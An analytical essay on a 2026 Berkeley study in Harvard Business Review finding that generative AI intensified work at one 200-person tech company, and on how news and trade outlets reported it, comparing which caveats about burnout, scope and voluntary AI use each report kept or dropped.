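# How the world's media reported the Berkeley study that found generative AI intensifies work

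## What the Berkeley researchers studied and what they reported

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* is a short article about how employees at one American technology company worked after they started using generative AI. *Harvard Business Review* (HBR), a management magazine, published it on 9 February 2026. Ranganathan is an associate professor at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ye is a doctoral student there. They reported that employees using AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work run into more of the day, often without being asked to.

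Within days, outlets in many countries retold the article as a story about burnout, overwork, productivity or jobs. By the day after publication, Fortune (2026) had told readers that AI could be burning workers out. Whether such versions are fair depends on what the two researchers did and how they worded their findings. The American Association for Physician Leadership, a professional body for doctors in management, has reprinted the full text of *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* under licence.

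### The company and the fieldwork

Ranganathan and Ye do not name the company, but they give its country, its industry and its size, about 200 employees. They studied it from April to December of "last year", meaning 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog the day the article appeared.

Ranganathan and Ye used ethnography, which combines long observation of people in their own setting with interviews. They observed the company in person two days a week, followed its internal communication channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. If every interview was with a different person, they spoke to roughly one employee in five.

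Ye described her research methods in more detail in an interview with Laura Counts for the Haas newsroom. She sat in on meetings, joined everyday conversations and watched which tools people used for which work. Her interviews were semi-structured, so she had topics to cover but could ask follow-up questions. She asked employees to walk her through their workflows and then consider what had changed since AI arrived: what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day.

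Ye told Counts that the two researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it, and wanted only to see how it was shaping ordinary working days. The question about workload arose during the fieldwork, when they noticed a pattern in how much effort people were putting in that did not fit the usual account of AI as labour-saving. Researchers who start without a hypothesis are less likely to look for the answer they want, but they also have no advance prediction that the evidence could have contradicted.

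The company paid for subscriptions to commercial AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. This matters because quotas for AI use would be expected to produce extra activity. Employees here took on the extra work largely on their own initiative because, as Ranganathan and Ye put it, AI made doing more feel possible and in many cases rewarding in itself.

### Three forms of intensification

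The term "work intensification" predates generative AI, and scholars often use it more narrowly than Ranganathan and Ye do. *Development of well-being after moving to telework*, a study of people who switched to remote work, cites a definition by Burchell that covers only the effort people put in while working. It also cites Green, who separates the time a person spends at work from the intensity of the work during that time. Ranganathan and Ye include both in "intensification", along with the widening of the job. Their use of the term therefore covers a designer who starts to write code, an engineer who sends a prompt in the evening, and anyone who simply works faster.

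Ranganathan and Ye use "task expansion" to mean workers taking on tasks that used to belong to others, or that they would not have attempted before. At this company, product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Others tried work they would earlier have outsourced, put off or avoided. The tools filled gaps in their knowledge and gave them immediate feedback, so they depended less on colleagues. Workers described this as "just trying things", but together the experiments widened their jobs. The researchers remark that employees increasingly absorbed work that might once have justified extra help or another hire. They give no figure for posts left unfilled, so the remark is only a hint about employment.

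Engineers then spent more time reviewing, correcting and guiding work that designers and other colleagues had produced with AI. They coached colleagues who were "vibe-coding", which means describing a program to an AI and largely accepting the code it produces. They also finished other people's half-done pull requests, the proposed changes to shared code that programmers review before accepting them. Much of this happened in chat threads or in a few minutes at someone's desk, so it would not have appeared in any schedule. Part of the engineers' extra work came from their colleagues' use of AI, and even an engineer who never used the tools might have had more to do.

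AI blurred the boundary between work and non-work by making tasks easy to start. Nobody had to face a blank page, so people slipped small amounts of work into what had been breaks. Many prompted the AI at lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than working, so it was easy to do in the evening or early in the morning. Some employees realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them as before.

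Ranganathan and Ye wrote that employees "extended work into more hours of the day". This describes when employees worked and doesn't establish how much their total working time increased. For example, a person who sends one prompt at nine in the evening has extended work into another hour of the day but may have added only thirty seconds to the total.

The remaining form of intensification is multitasking. Employees wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, ran several agents (AI programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) at once, or revived long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background. Feeling that they had a "partner" gave them a sense of momentum, but they also constantly switched attention, frequently checked the AI's output and accumulated open tasks. Many told the researchers that they were doing more at once and felt more pressure than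 before they used AI.

### How one change fed the next

Ranganathan and Ye link these changes in a self-reinforcing cycle. AI speeds up certain tasks, and colleagues come to treat the faster pace as normal, which raises expectations of speed even if no manager has demanded it. Workers then rely more on AI to keep up. As they do, they attempt a wider range of tasks, which gives them more work and a more tightly packed day. The time AI saved goes into new work instead of rest. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more."

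Ye gave Counts a slightly different description of the cycle. She said that greater capability leads to greater output, output raises expectations, and what began as extra effort becomes the standard people have to meet. She also said that such a cycle "can form", whereas the article said that the changes at the company had already "produced" one. The difference is small, but it bears on how much confidence the cycle deserves. An observer on site can see an engineer answer more questions or hear a designer talk of pressure, but can't see the whole cycle. The researchers inferred it from such observations. It is a plausible explanation, but they report no test of it against others, such as a busy year for the company or a shortage of staff.

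### What they recommend

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies adopt a three-part "AI practice," a set of norms for how people use AI, when they should stop, and how far work should expand as AI makes more of it possible. They do not think companies can leave the problem to employees' self-control.

Intentional pauses are short, planned breaks in the flow of work. A team might, for instance, have to produce one argument against a major decision and one explicit link to the organisation's goals before the decision becomes final. Sequencing means controlling when work moves forward. Teams would batch non-urgent notifications, hold updates until a natural break and protect periods without interruptions. Human grounding means setting aside time for people to talk to each other, in brief check-ins or shared reflection, because AI lets them work alone for longer. Ranganathan and Ye also argue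 that these conversations help creativity, because new ideas depend on hearing several people's perspectives and an AI offers a single blended one.

These suggestions are sensible, but the researchers do not report that the company tested any of them. They write that pauses "would not slow work overall" and that sequencing lets teams keep up their output, but they offer no evidence for either claim.

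### Findings and warnings

The article describes what happened at the company and what may result. Readers can usually tell the two apart by the verbs.

| Subject | Standing | How Ranganathan and Ye word it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster pace, wider range of tasks, work in more hours of the day | Observed | Plain past tense, about this company |
| More open tasks, more switching and checking | Observed | Plain past tense |
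| More pressure; feeling no less busy | Observed, through workers' own accounts | "Many workers"; "several participants" |
| Breaks that no longer refresh | Observed, through workers' own accounts | "Some workers" |
| Self-reinforcing cycle | Inferred | Past tense in the article; "can form" in Ye's interview |
| Burnout, weakened decisions, more errors | Warned of | Mostly "can" |
| Lower-quality work, turnover | Warned of | "Can give way to" |

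Ranganathan and Ye found that these employees worked faster, on more kinds of task and under more pressure. They warned that burnout, more mistakes and resignations could follow, but they describe no employee who burned out or quit, and no piece of work that got worse. A news report that says any of this happened to the employees presents a warning as a finding.

Research outside the article also distinguishes work intensification from exhaustion. In *Empowerment approach or burden avoidance*, a study of bosses who expect answers after hours, Zheng, Li and Shi (2026) asked 124 employees of Chinese finance and IT service firms to fill in questionnaires over five working days. They treat work intensification as a person's perception that demands have grown, with a faster pace and longer hours, and exhaustion as a state that may result. Someone can experience either without the other, at least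 for a time, so researchers interested in both need to ask about each separately.

Ranganathan and Ye's warning is still reasonable. *Development of well-being after moving to telework* summarizes earlier research that links intensified work to emotional exhaustion, fatigue, stress and lower job satisfaction. That research doesn't show whether the intensified work at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied also came with exhaustion.

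Some of the later confusion comes from the article itself, because Ranganathan and Ye do not keep to their own distinction. Near the beginning they write that workload creep, the gradual and often unnoticed growth of what a worker has to do, "can in turn lead to" cognitive fatigue, burnout and poorer decisions. Further down they drop the "can" and write that "the cumulative effect is fatigue, burnout" and increasing difficulty in leaving work behind. They present no new evidence about burnout between the two passages. Journalists could therefore cite the researchers' own words whether they reported burnout as a possible risk or as an established harm.

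The scope of the claim also varies within the article. Ranganathan and Ye write in the body that the tools "didn't reduce work" at the one company they studied, but the headline uses the present tense, "doesn't", and isn't limited to that company. Towards the end they write of the "natural tendency" of AI-assisted work, which is a great deal to conclude from 200 people in one industry.

HBR went further in its standfirst, the short summary under the headline. There it wrote that an eight-month study "found that these tools made productivity surge", and it listed cognitive fatigue and unsustainable hours among the other things that had surged. These claims are stronger than those in the article itself. The researchers do mention an early surge in productivity, but they report only that several employees felt more productive. They give no figures for hours worked, and they use "unsustainable"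 to describe what such changes can become. Editors often write standfirsts, so the wording may not be the researchers' own. But a reporter in a hurry would have had no reason to care who wrote it, since it appeared on HBR's page and looked like a summary of results.

Ye was more careful in conversation. She told Counts she was most surprised by the gap between how people described single moments with the AI and how they described their work as a whole. While prompting and trying things out, they spoke of momentum and of being able to do more. When they stepped back, "a different tone sometimes emerged", and they described themselves as busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. She concluded that intensification can feel good in short bursts while strain builds up over time. "Strain" is a milder word than "burnout", and the standfirst has no qualifier like "sometimes".

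### What one company can show

This design is good at catching work that nobody counts. An employee who sends a prompt over lunch may not think of it as working, and Ranganathan and Ye say that such actions rarely felt like more work. A questionnaire about overtime would probably miss both the prompt and the engineer's coaching at a colleague's desk. A researcher who is in the building two days a week for eight months can notice both, and can ask people how one thing led to another. The study is good evidence of how AI might add to work when no manager orders it.

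The article offers much weaker evidence on how often work intensifies, how large the effect is and how far AI caused it. It has no comparison group, such as a team without the tools or a similar company that had not bought them. Its before-and-after comparisons rely at least partly on employees' memories of how they worked before. It describes quantities with words like "many", "several" and "some". Ranganathan and Ye do not explain how they chose the people they interviewed, and keen users of AI may have had more to say in interviews about it. They report neither total hours worked nor any measure of output, so readers cannot tell from the article whether the company got more done, or whether the results were worth the effort.

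Studies with a comparison group can produce different results. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a large field experiment in which AI saved knowledge workers time without detectably changing the mix of tasks they did. That seems to conflict with the task expansion the Berkeley researchers reported. The review also describes a two-year study of software that completes code as a programmer types. Developers in that study moved towards core coding and away from project management, whereas engineers at the company the Berkeley researchers studied took on more coaching and review. The findings may be compatible, since the tools differed and an experiment can miss informal favours that an ethnographer would see. Still, they are a reason to doubt that AI-assisted work in general tends to follow the pattern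 found at one company.

A count of hours alone would not have shown whether AI was lengthening the working day. ActivTrak, a workplace productivity company, later compared the working days of AI users and non-users but could not establish that AI caused the longer ones, as Tech Times UK pointed out in *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026).

The missing measurements matter most for burnout, because news coverage spread that word worldwide. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It has three dimensions: exhaustion; mental distance from the job, or cynicism about it; and reduced professional efficacy. WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition, but its definition is much more specific than being tired of work. The employees'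 reports of pressure and of breaks that no longer refreshed them are relevant to exhaustion but do not establish it. Ranganathan and Ye report nothing about cynicism. Their evidence on efficacy points away from burnout, since employees felt that they could do more than before. That feeling might fade, and the researchers expect the early excitement to fade, but they do not report seeing it turn into burnout.

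Researchers already have questionnaires that measure work intensification. *Leaders' mental health in times of crisis* used a seven-item scale, with statements about finding it harder to take breaks, having broader job responsibilities and dealing with work matters outside working hours. These statements resemble the Berkeley researchers' themes. If Ranganathan and Ye had published such scores from the start and end of their eight months, readers could have seen how many employees the changes affected and by how much. A separate burnout questionnaire could have shown whether exhaustion rose as well.

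A full paper may yet supply some of this. Ranganathan and Ye called their study "in-progress research", and the HBR article was an early report for managers, without the account of methods that a journal would expect. No full paper was known as of early December 2026. *What Capital After Labor* (June 2026), a paper on the return that companies get from their staff, cites the magazine article for the study. Ten months is not long in academic publishing, so the delay does not suggest a problem with the research. But the newspapers, consultants and scholars who took up the study in 2026 were relying on a magazine article of a few pages or on one another's accounts.

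## The first reports in English, 9 to 11 February 2026

Programmers were among the first to respond to Ranganathan and Ye's article. On 9 February, the day HBR published it, Willison linked to it on his blog. He wrote that it matched what he had been noticing in his own work, where the productivity boost that large language models can provide "is exhausting". He quoted the passage about multitasking at length and said that he often ran two or three projects in parallel himself. He got a great deal done, but after an hour or two his mental energy for the day felt almost gone. He had also talked to people who were losing sleep because they could not resist building another feature with "just one more prompt".

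Willison described intense work lasting only an hour or two, while the people losing sleep were working longer. Ranganathan and Ye count both as intensification, so readers who had experienced either could recognize it in their article. Willison mentioned burnout only once, as something the researchers want their "AI practice" to help companies avoid.

Some programmers had been talking about exhaustion before the article came out. On 6 February Willison posted a remark by another programmer, Tom Dale, that nearly every software engineer he had talked to was going through some degree of mental health crisis. Dale mentioned compulsive use of agents and "near-manic episodes", and he thought anxiety about losing a job was only part of it. Ranganathan and Ye reported nothing so severe. Reactions like these make their account more believable for programmers who run several agents at once, but they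 can't show how common the experience is, because programmers who had gained free time from AI had less reason to post about it.

Willison's post then reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where readers disagreed about who was to blame. One commenter thought managers could avoid the problem by being realistic and not pushing people too far. Another quoted Ranganathan and Ye's explanation that the company did not mandate AI and that workers did more on their own initiative. The commenter introduced the quotation with a line that echoes a Radiohead song, beginning "You do it to yourself". This second comment was closer to the article, in which expectations rise without any manager pushing.

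### How burnout became the lead

Fortune published *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect it was supposed to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) early in the afternoon of 10 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez opened by saying that AI was making workers more productive but "could also be burning them out". This put one of the researchers' warnings ahead of their findings, though he kept the qualifier "could". He also reported that the research was in progress, that it covered one unnamed firm of 200 people and that nobody had forced the employees to use AI.

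He was less careful about productivity. He wrote that the "skyrocketing productivity" AI had promised was already taking hold in corporate America, including at the firm in the study, but Ranganathan and Ye published no measure of output for either. He also wrote that a focus on productivity "could potentially lead to lower-quality work, the researchers found", which presents a possibility as a finding. Fortune's headline is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI was already raising productivity as promised. It makes sense only if AI was supposed to leave people with less work.

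Fortune added comments from two people outside the study. Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker who directs a programme at Elevate Point in Brooklyn, said people who fill their breaks with tasks lose the chance to recharge and give up relationships with colleagues. She thought they could become less productive over time. Josh Cardoz, chief creative and learning officer at Sponge, who advises organisations on AI, said leaders should define what fluency with AI means in each role, ask employees for their views and make sure quality does not suffer.

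Silverstein's comments fit the researchers' warning about breaks, but they are a professional's opinion about workers in general and add no evidence about this company. Cardoz advised companies to lift up the employees who already make the most of AI, but praising the fastest people could speed up the cycle of rising expectations that Ranganathan and Ye describe.

Entrepreneur's version, also from 10 February, was three short paragraphs long. In *New Alarming Study Reveals AI Is Making Us Work More, Not Less*, Small (2026) wrote that AI was "actually making you work more" and presented this as the finding of an eight-month study. The "us" and "you" include every reader of the magazine, although the researchers had studied employees at a single US technology company, as Small did say. He left out that the research was unfinished and that the company had not required anyone to use AI; he used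 "voluntarily" only to describe the longer hours. He named task expansion and blurred boundaries as the "main culprits" but omitted multitasking, the part that Willison had recognised most strongly.

Small also wrote that the researchers "tracked 200 employees". The company had about 200 employees in total, and nothing in the researchers' article suggests that they followed each one. Willison had used a similar shorthand the day before when he called the research a study of 200 employees.

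The boldest claim in Entrepreneur's report is that "Cognitive fatigue and burnout offset any productivity gains." To establish that, the researchers would have needed to know how much more the company produced with AI, how many of its employees burned out and how much output it lost as a result. They published none of these figures. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Small's next sentence, that companies need norms to stop "short-term wins" from turning into overwork. If burnout had already offset any gains, there would be no wins left to protect. Entrepreneur's standfirst is milder and refers only to productivity that "risks burnout".

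TechCrunch, a technology news site, wrote about burnout among the keenest users of AI and used the phrase "burnout machines" to describe companies. Ranganathan and Ye do not compare keen users with reluctant ones, though it is reasonable to guess that the people who use AI most would feel the strain first.

Axios's *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026), published on 10 February, gave the good news first, that AI was making workers "more productive, rather than obsolete". The bad news was that employers might come to expect that productivity regularly, which would lead to pressure and burnout. This is simpler than what Ranganathan and Ye described, in which colleagues get used to the faster pace whether or not the employer asks for more. Axios's readers could conclude that an employer would prevent the trouble by keeping its demands steady.

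Axios went on to list task expansion, blurred boundaries and multitasking as three ways AI had increased productivity, though Ranganathan and Ye had presented them as ways it had intensified work. Productivity is the output from a given amount of work, so someone who sends prompts over lunch is working more but not necessarily more productively. The researchers saw these changes as drawbacks, but Axios presented them as evidence of a benefit.

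Axios also cited an MIT Media Lab study of people writing essays, in which regular ChatGPT users did worse than their peers on several measures, as evidence that long-term use of AI may be unhealthy. The worry there is that people think too little when AI helps them, which is almost the opposite of having too much to do.

The reporters chose to put burnout first, probably because everyone knows the word. "Work intensification" is a scholarly term that a reporter has to explain, and it is hard to make an alarming headline out of designers writing code or engineers sending prompts at lunch. Ye did not use the word "burnout" in her interview with Counts, but she and Ranganathan had used it in the magazine, so reporters did not have to invent the connection.

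### Steam engines, looms and layoffs

Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, focused more on why people with faster tools end up with more work. Its article *A new UC Berkeley study found that AI didn't lighten workers' loads* appeared the day after the HBR article, and the headline continued "It just gave them more to do." The newsletter drew a general rule from the study: when technology makes work easier, people do more of it. It supported this with three examples. More efficient steam engines increased coal consumption. Power looms made weaving far more productive, but factories could then demand much higher quotas, and weavers worked harder. Self-checkout machines gave cashiers the extra job of supervising them.

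Economists call the first of these the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it in 1865. People can save effort on every task and still put in more effort overall. Suppose a prototype used to take a designer ten hours, so she never built one, and AI cuts that to two hours. If she now builds five, she has added ten hours of work. Whether total work rises depends on how many new tasks people take on and how much time they save on the old ones. Ranganathan and Ye counted neither, so their findings are consistent with the paradox but don't test it.

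The loom and the self-checkout machine are weaker comparisons, because factory owners set the quotas and shops install the machines. At the company in the study, as Tech Brew had reported a few paragraphs earlier, nobody had to use AI. The case was unusual because employees expanded their own jobs, which neither example helps to explain.

On 11 February, disassociated's blog post *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026) made the historical argument more sweepingly. It guessed that earlier generations had heard promises of a two-day working week, but said "all computers did was free up time to do yet more work". Saving time on tasks can lead to more work, but people have also taken some of the time saved as time off. Working hours in industrial countries are much shorter today than in the age of the power loom, partly because of laws and trade unions.

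Tech Brew and Axios both mentioned layoffs, which Ranganathan and Ye do not report at the company they studied. Tech Brew wrote that employers and others had attributed more than 50,000 US job cuts in 2025 to AI, but it doubted whether many of the companies blaming AI had tools that could replace their workers. Axios cited Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, and wrote that AI "was responsible for" nearly 55,000. Axios's claim is stronger, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Tech Brew then weakened its caution by adding, straight after describing the Berkeley study, that a smaller crew of employees was already taking on more work. Readers could easily think that the company in the study had cut staff.

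Tech Brew also wrote of companies "thrilled by the prospect of more work for less pay". Pay does not come into the researchers' findings.

### Who gains from the extra work

Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* was the most openly political of these reports. "AI-pilled" is slang for being converted to AI. Gizmodo compared the workplace to "hell on earth", but said a founder who hoped to become a billionaire would probably like working there, and start-up employees who owned part of the company might too. It said a hospital receptionist or a school administrator would have to do other people's work, with interrupted breaks and postponed hiring, and would get no such reward.

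This is a fair question, since Ranganathan and Ye write for managers and say little about who benefits when employees do more. Gizmodo's evidence for its answer is thin. It cited a 2024 Pew survey in which 64 per cent of US workers were highly satisfied with their relationships with co-workers but only 37 per cent with skills development. From this it argued that having fewer colleagues and more to learn would not make most people happier. The figures reasonably support the point about colleagues but not the one about learning, because people who are dissatisfied with skills development may want more of it. Some employees in the Berkeley study plainly enjoyed trying new things.

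Gizmodo also embellished some details. It said employees were "usurping" one another's roles and "furtively" giving tasks to AI in meetings, where the researchers describe people experimenting and engineers helping colleagues at their desks. Otherwise, it was among the most careful reports. It described the study as in-progress research at one company that had not mandated AI use, and it did not mention burnout.

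Gizmodo also asked whether the employees' greater productivity, which Fortune and Axios had taken for granted, might be an illusion. It cited an anonymous worker at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, who had written to the newsletter Blood in the Machine the year before. The worker said that generative AI needed so much proofreading and troubleshooting that its value was doubtful, and that staff were working harder and sometimes longer for no extra pay. One unhappy employee at another firm is weak evidence, but the doubt is reasonable because the HBR article reports only that several employees felt more productive.

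### One sentence about burnout in three reports

Early in their article, Ranganathan and Ye warn that workload creep can cause "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". Reporters at Fortune and Entrepreneur handled that sentence in three ways.

Quiroz-Gutierrez paraphrased the researchers' sentence about workload creep. He wrote that "nonstop work has the potential to lead to problems down the line", such as a blurred boundary between work and non-work, burnout and cognitive fatigue. He kept the uncertainty but replaced workload creep with the more extreme "nonstop work". He also listed the blurred boundary as a risk, although the researchers had already observed it.

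The researchers had listed fatigue, burnout and weakened decision-making together as harms that can occur. In Entrepreneur, Small dropped the "can" and reported fatigue and burnout as having already happened. He added that they cancelled any gains in productivity, which the original does not say. In his next sentence, he presented weakened decision-making as something companies could still prevent.

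The last of these reports was the most faithful. On 11 February Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta and YouTube's teen addiction trial begins*, opened Fortune's technology newsletter with the study before turning to the trial. He quoted the researchers' sentence word for word, including "can", and described it as a warning. He then added "and ultimately to lower quality work and turnover". Ranganathan and Ye had put that differently, writing that an early surge in productivity can give way to such problems, but Oreskovic kept their caution. He implied that the harm was certain only in his closing phrase, "A Faustian bargain for the knowledge worker".

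Oreskovic's item and Small's are about the same length, so lack of space does not explain why only Oreskovic's kept the "can". He was quoting, so the word came with the quotation, while Small was summarising and would have had to decide that it was worth keeping.

Axios quoted the list of harms from the later sentence, in which Ranganathan and Ye drop the "can". But it introduced the list by saying that overwork "can" impair judgment and cause these harms, which is a more cautious claim than the researchers had made.

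### Which qualifications survived

Oreskovic was careful about burnout but did not mention that the study covered a single company, writing instead that "people who use generative AI tools at work" end up doing more. The table compares how the reports treated burnout and the three qualifications that most limit what the study can show.

| Report | In progress | One company | Voluntary use of AI | Burnout |
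| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune | Kept | Kept | Kept | Possible |
| Small, Entrepreneur | Dropped | Kept | Dropped; only the extra hours are voluntary | A risk in the standfirst, a fact in the text |
| Tech Brew | Kept, as "ongoing" | Kept | Kept | Possible |
| Axios | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Possible |
| Gizmodo | Kept | Kept | Kept | Not mentioned |
| Oreskovic, Fortune's newsletter | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Possible |

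Reporters most often kept the detail that the study covered one company, perhaps because a 200-person technology firm gives a story a setting. Small still generalised from the firm in his headline, as did Quiroz-Gutierrez when he moved from it to corporate America. Reporters more often left out that the research was "in progress", which adds nothing to the story and sounds less newsworthy than "a new study". Without that detail, readers had no way of knowing that the researchers might still revise their account.

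Leaving out that AI use was voluntary changes the meaning of the story more than leaving out either of the other details. Readers who don't know that employees could have chosen not to use AI will probably assume that the company pushed them into the extra work.

Some early accounts got the researchers' affiliations wrong. Both work at Berkeley, but Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, credited Yale as well. crypto.jobs' *Research Shows AI Tools Intensify Workloads Rather Than Reduce Them* (2026), dated 10 February, also named "UC Berkeley and Yale" and said that AI often leads to employee burnout. Because the two sites serve the same industry, they probably did not add Yale independently. One may have followed the other, or both may have used the same faulty account. Decrypt was also wrong to call burnout widespread, which implies that someone had counted the employees who burned out.

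## How technology and professional publications adapted the story for their readers

Technology and trade publications covered the study in the days after the general press did. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine for computing professionals, published *AI Is Making Us Work Harder, Not Better* (2026) on 12 February. CIO, which is written for heads of IT, followed a day later with *AI introduction can lead to employee burnout* (2026), and the business-technology title iStart published Wright's (2026) *AI’s hidden catch* on 18 February. Many of these readers could act on the story because they buy AI tools, set the rules for using them or write code with them. The reports differ most in the details they stress, the people they hold responsible and the other research they cite.

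### Savings on staff

ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* gave its readers, who manage company IT, a reason to welcome part of the finding. ITPro said that employees who used AI to take on a wider range of work helped companies by "reducing the need to bring in external help or boost headcount". Ranganathan and Ye had said only that such work might previously have justified more help or another hire, and they reported no savings on staff.

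Any estimate of the saving would also have to account for the engineers' time. Suppose a product manager uses AI to build a small tool that the company would have paid a contractor to build, and an engineer then spends two days repairing it. The company has saved the contractor's fee but lost two days of engineering, and that loss does not appear in any budget. ITPro reported in its next paragraph that engineers had more code to review, but it did not discuss whether this cancelled the benefit it had just described.

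Tom's Hardware, whose readers are mostly PC enthusiasts, focused on competence in *Using AI actually increases burnout despite productivity improvements, study shows*. The article said that employees were taking on tasks they "really weren't qualified to do", often with lacklustre results, and that the company would have done better to give such jobs to a professional or hire more people.

The work that ITPro counted as a saving was a false economy according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers' evidence supports Tom's Hardware somewhat more, since engineers had to correct their colleagues' work and finish their half-done pull requests. But Ranganathan and Ye did not compare the quality of the colleagues' work with that of a specialist or a new employee. Nobody would have done some of this work without AI, and in those cases a rough prototype may be better than none.

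Tom's Hardware also suggested that workers should worry less about losing their roles to AI than about losing them to colleagues who use it. Ranganathan and Ye do not describe anyone losing a role to a colleague who used AI.

### Gains and errors that nobody measured

The HBR article has no measure of output, yet several publications described how large the productivity gain was. EMARKETER's version for marketers, *AI speeds output but expands workload and pressure*, stated flatly that "Productivity rose". CIO wrote that, according to the research, AI's benefits had been "somewhat overhyped". Tom's Hardware called the gain marginal.

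CIO arrived at its wording by comparing the study with a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could raise global output by 15 per cent over a decade. A study of one company of 200 people can't confirm or refute a forecast about the world economy. Ranganathan and Ye found that the employees they studied could do more with AI than before, which intensified their work. They didn't argue that AI does less than its makers claim.

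Tom's Hardware made the most specific claim, that workers who thought AI had greatly raised their output "were more often getting a little more done". To establish that, the Berkeley researchers would have needed to compare what employees thought they had produced with what they had actually produced. Information Age cited a comparison of that kind by other researchers, which found that developers felt 20 per cent faster when coding with AI but took 19 per cent longer. That result was already circulating in February 2026, so it is weak evidence about the coding tools of late 2026. Tom's Hardware alluded to similar work earlier in its article, and its writer may have carried the idea over into the description of the Berkeley study.

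Tom's Hardware also reported "more unforced errors and more frequent employee burnout" as results, but Ye had only warned Counts that constant switching and reduced recovery "can impair judgment and increase errors". The engineers' corrections show that some AI-assisted work had faults, but not that the company as a whole made more mistakes than before, because engineers also review and correct code written without AI.

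In the same article, Tom's Hardware wrote that the study's hypothesis, that AI work begets more work, "proved accurate". But Ye said that she and Ranganathan had started without a fixed hypothesis. The mistake makes the study sound like a successful test of a prediction, which would be stronger evidence than an explanation the researchers developed during the fieldwork. Tom's Hardware also called it "the Harvard study", which may have added to the impression, though Harvard's connection is that it owns the magazine that published the findings.

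The article's writer wondered whether people use AI a little like social media, chasing the quick satisfaction of a reply, but said that the study "doesn't take this speculative leap", so readers could tell that the idea was a guess. The article included no similar note about the marginal gains or the errors.

### Support from other research

Most of these publications cited other studies alongside the Berkeley one. Many of those studies concerned something else, though a reader would naturally assume that they all reached similar conclusions. ITPro cited research by the software company Atlassian, by Microsoft and by the AI company Anthropic. *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*, Landymore's article for the technology news site Futurism, cited an MIT study and research on "workslop", among others. Information Age relied heavily on surveys by Workday, which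 sells software for managing staff, and Section, an AI consultancy.

| Research | Cited by | What it measured, as cited | Relation to the Berkeley findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlassian | ITPro | Developers' time savings and overwork | Close, but with a different cause |
| Microsoft | ITPro | Problem-solving and critical thinking | Different subject |
| Anthropic | ITPro | How people form skills | Different subject |
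| MIT | Landymore | Revenue growth at companies using AI | Different subject |
| Workslop survey | Landymore | Poor AI-made work passed to colleagues | Overlaps with the engineers' corrections |
| Workday | Information Age | Time saved and time spent checking | Overlaps with the checking of AI output |
| Section | Information Age | Skill with AI and time saved | Mostly about people who use AI too little |

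Atlassian's research, which found that developers saved ten hours a week with AI and were still overworked, is the closest match to the Berkeley study. But ITPro attributed the overwork to "organizational inefficiencies", whereas Ranganathan and Ye say people filled the time they saved with new tasks. An IT manager who accepted Atlassian's explanation would repair the company's processes, but if Ranganathan and Ye are right, the manager would also have to limit how far people's jobs expand. Otherwise, a more efficient company might give people more time to fill.

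"Workslop" is another related term. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* attributes it to Stanford researchers and a consulting firm, who surveyed 1,150 workers and defined it as work that "masquerades as good work" but doesn't meaningfully advance the task. Recipients thought less of the colleagues who had sent it. Landymore compared these recipients to the engineers who had to fix vibe-coded programs. The extra labour is similar, but the social situation may differ, because a designer who asks an engineer to help finish some code isn't passing it off as good. Ranganathan and Ye describe much of this help as informal coaching.

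Landymore used the study in a wider case against the AI industry's promise of "productivity miracles". He cited the MIT finding that the vast majority of companies adopting AI had seen no meaningful revenue growth, research in which AI agents often failed at common office tasks, and a survey in which 40 per cent of white-collar workers outside management said AI saved them no time. This evidence may count against the industry's promises, but it doesn't support the Berkeley researchers' explanation, in which the cycle begins when AI speeds up a task. Someone who saves no time with AI has no spare time to fill, so if that person is working harder, there must be another reason, perhaps the need to correct bad output.

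Information Age had the same difficulty with Workday's survey of 3,200 employees. The magazine reported that employees saved between one and seven hours a week with AI but spent nearly 40 per cent of "their time" checking its output and fixing mistakes. In a 40-hour week, that would be about 16 hours, more than twice the largest saving. The figure makes more sense as a share of the time AI saved, which would mean employees still saved time overall. Workday also found that only 14 per cent consistently got clear benefits from AI, and that 77 per cent spent at least as long reviewing its work as reviewing work by people.

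Rework and intensification can occur together, and the Berkeley employees did check AI output often. But better tools should affect the two problems differently. A more reliable AI needs less correction, so rework should shrink. It would also let people attempt still more tasks, which could intensify their work further if Ranganathan and Ye are right. Information Age's short description of the story, "Employees spend too much time checking its output", emphasizes rework, the problem that better software might solve.

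The magazine did cite contrary evidence, including productivity gains at Procter & Gamble and Boston Consulting Group. It also cited a study of 300 Australian employees to show that results vary. In that study, 30 per cent saw no productivity benefit, but most of the 300 may have benefited.

### Who the reports held responsible

Ranganathan and Ye want the organisation to set the limits, even though they wrote that employees took on more by choice. Ye helped to explain why when she told Counts that the expansion "often feels self-driven" at first, before expectations rise. An employee may therefore volunteer for extra work and later be unable to refuse it. Reporters tended to hold the worker responsible when they concentrated on the voluntary start, and the employer when they concentrated on the later pressure.

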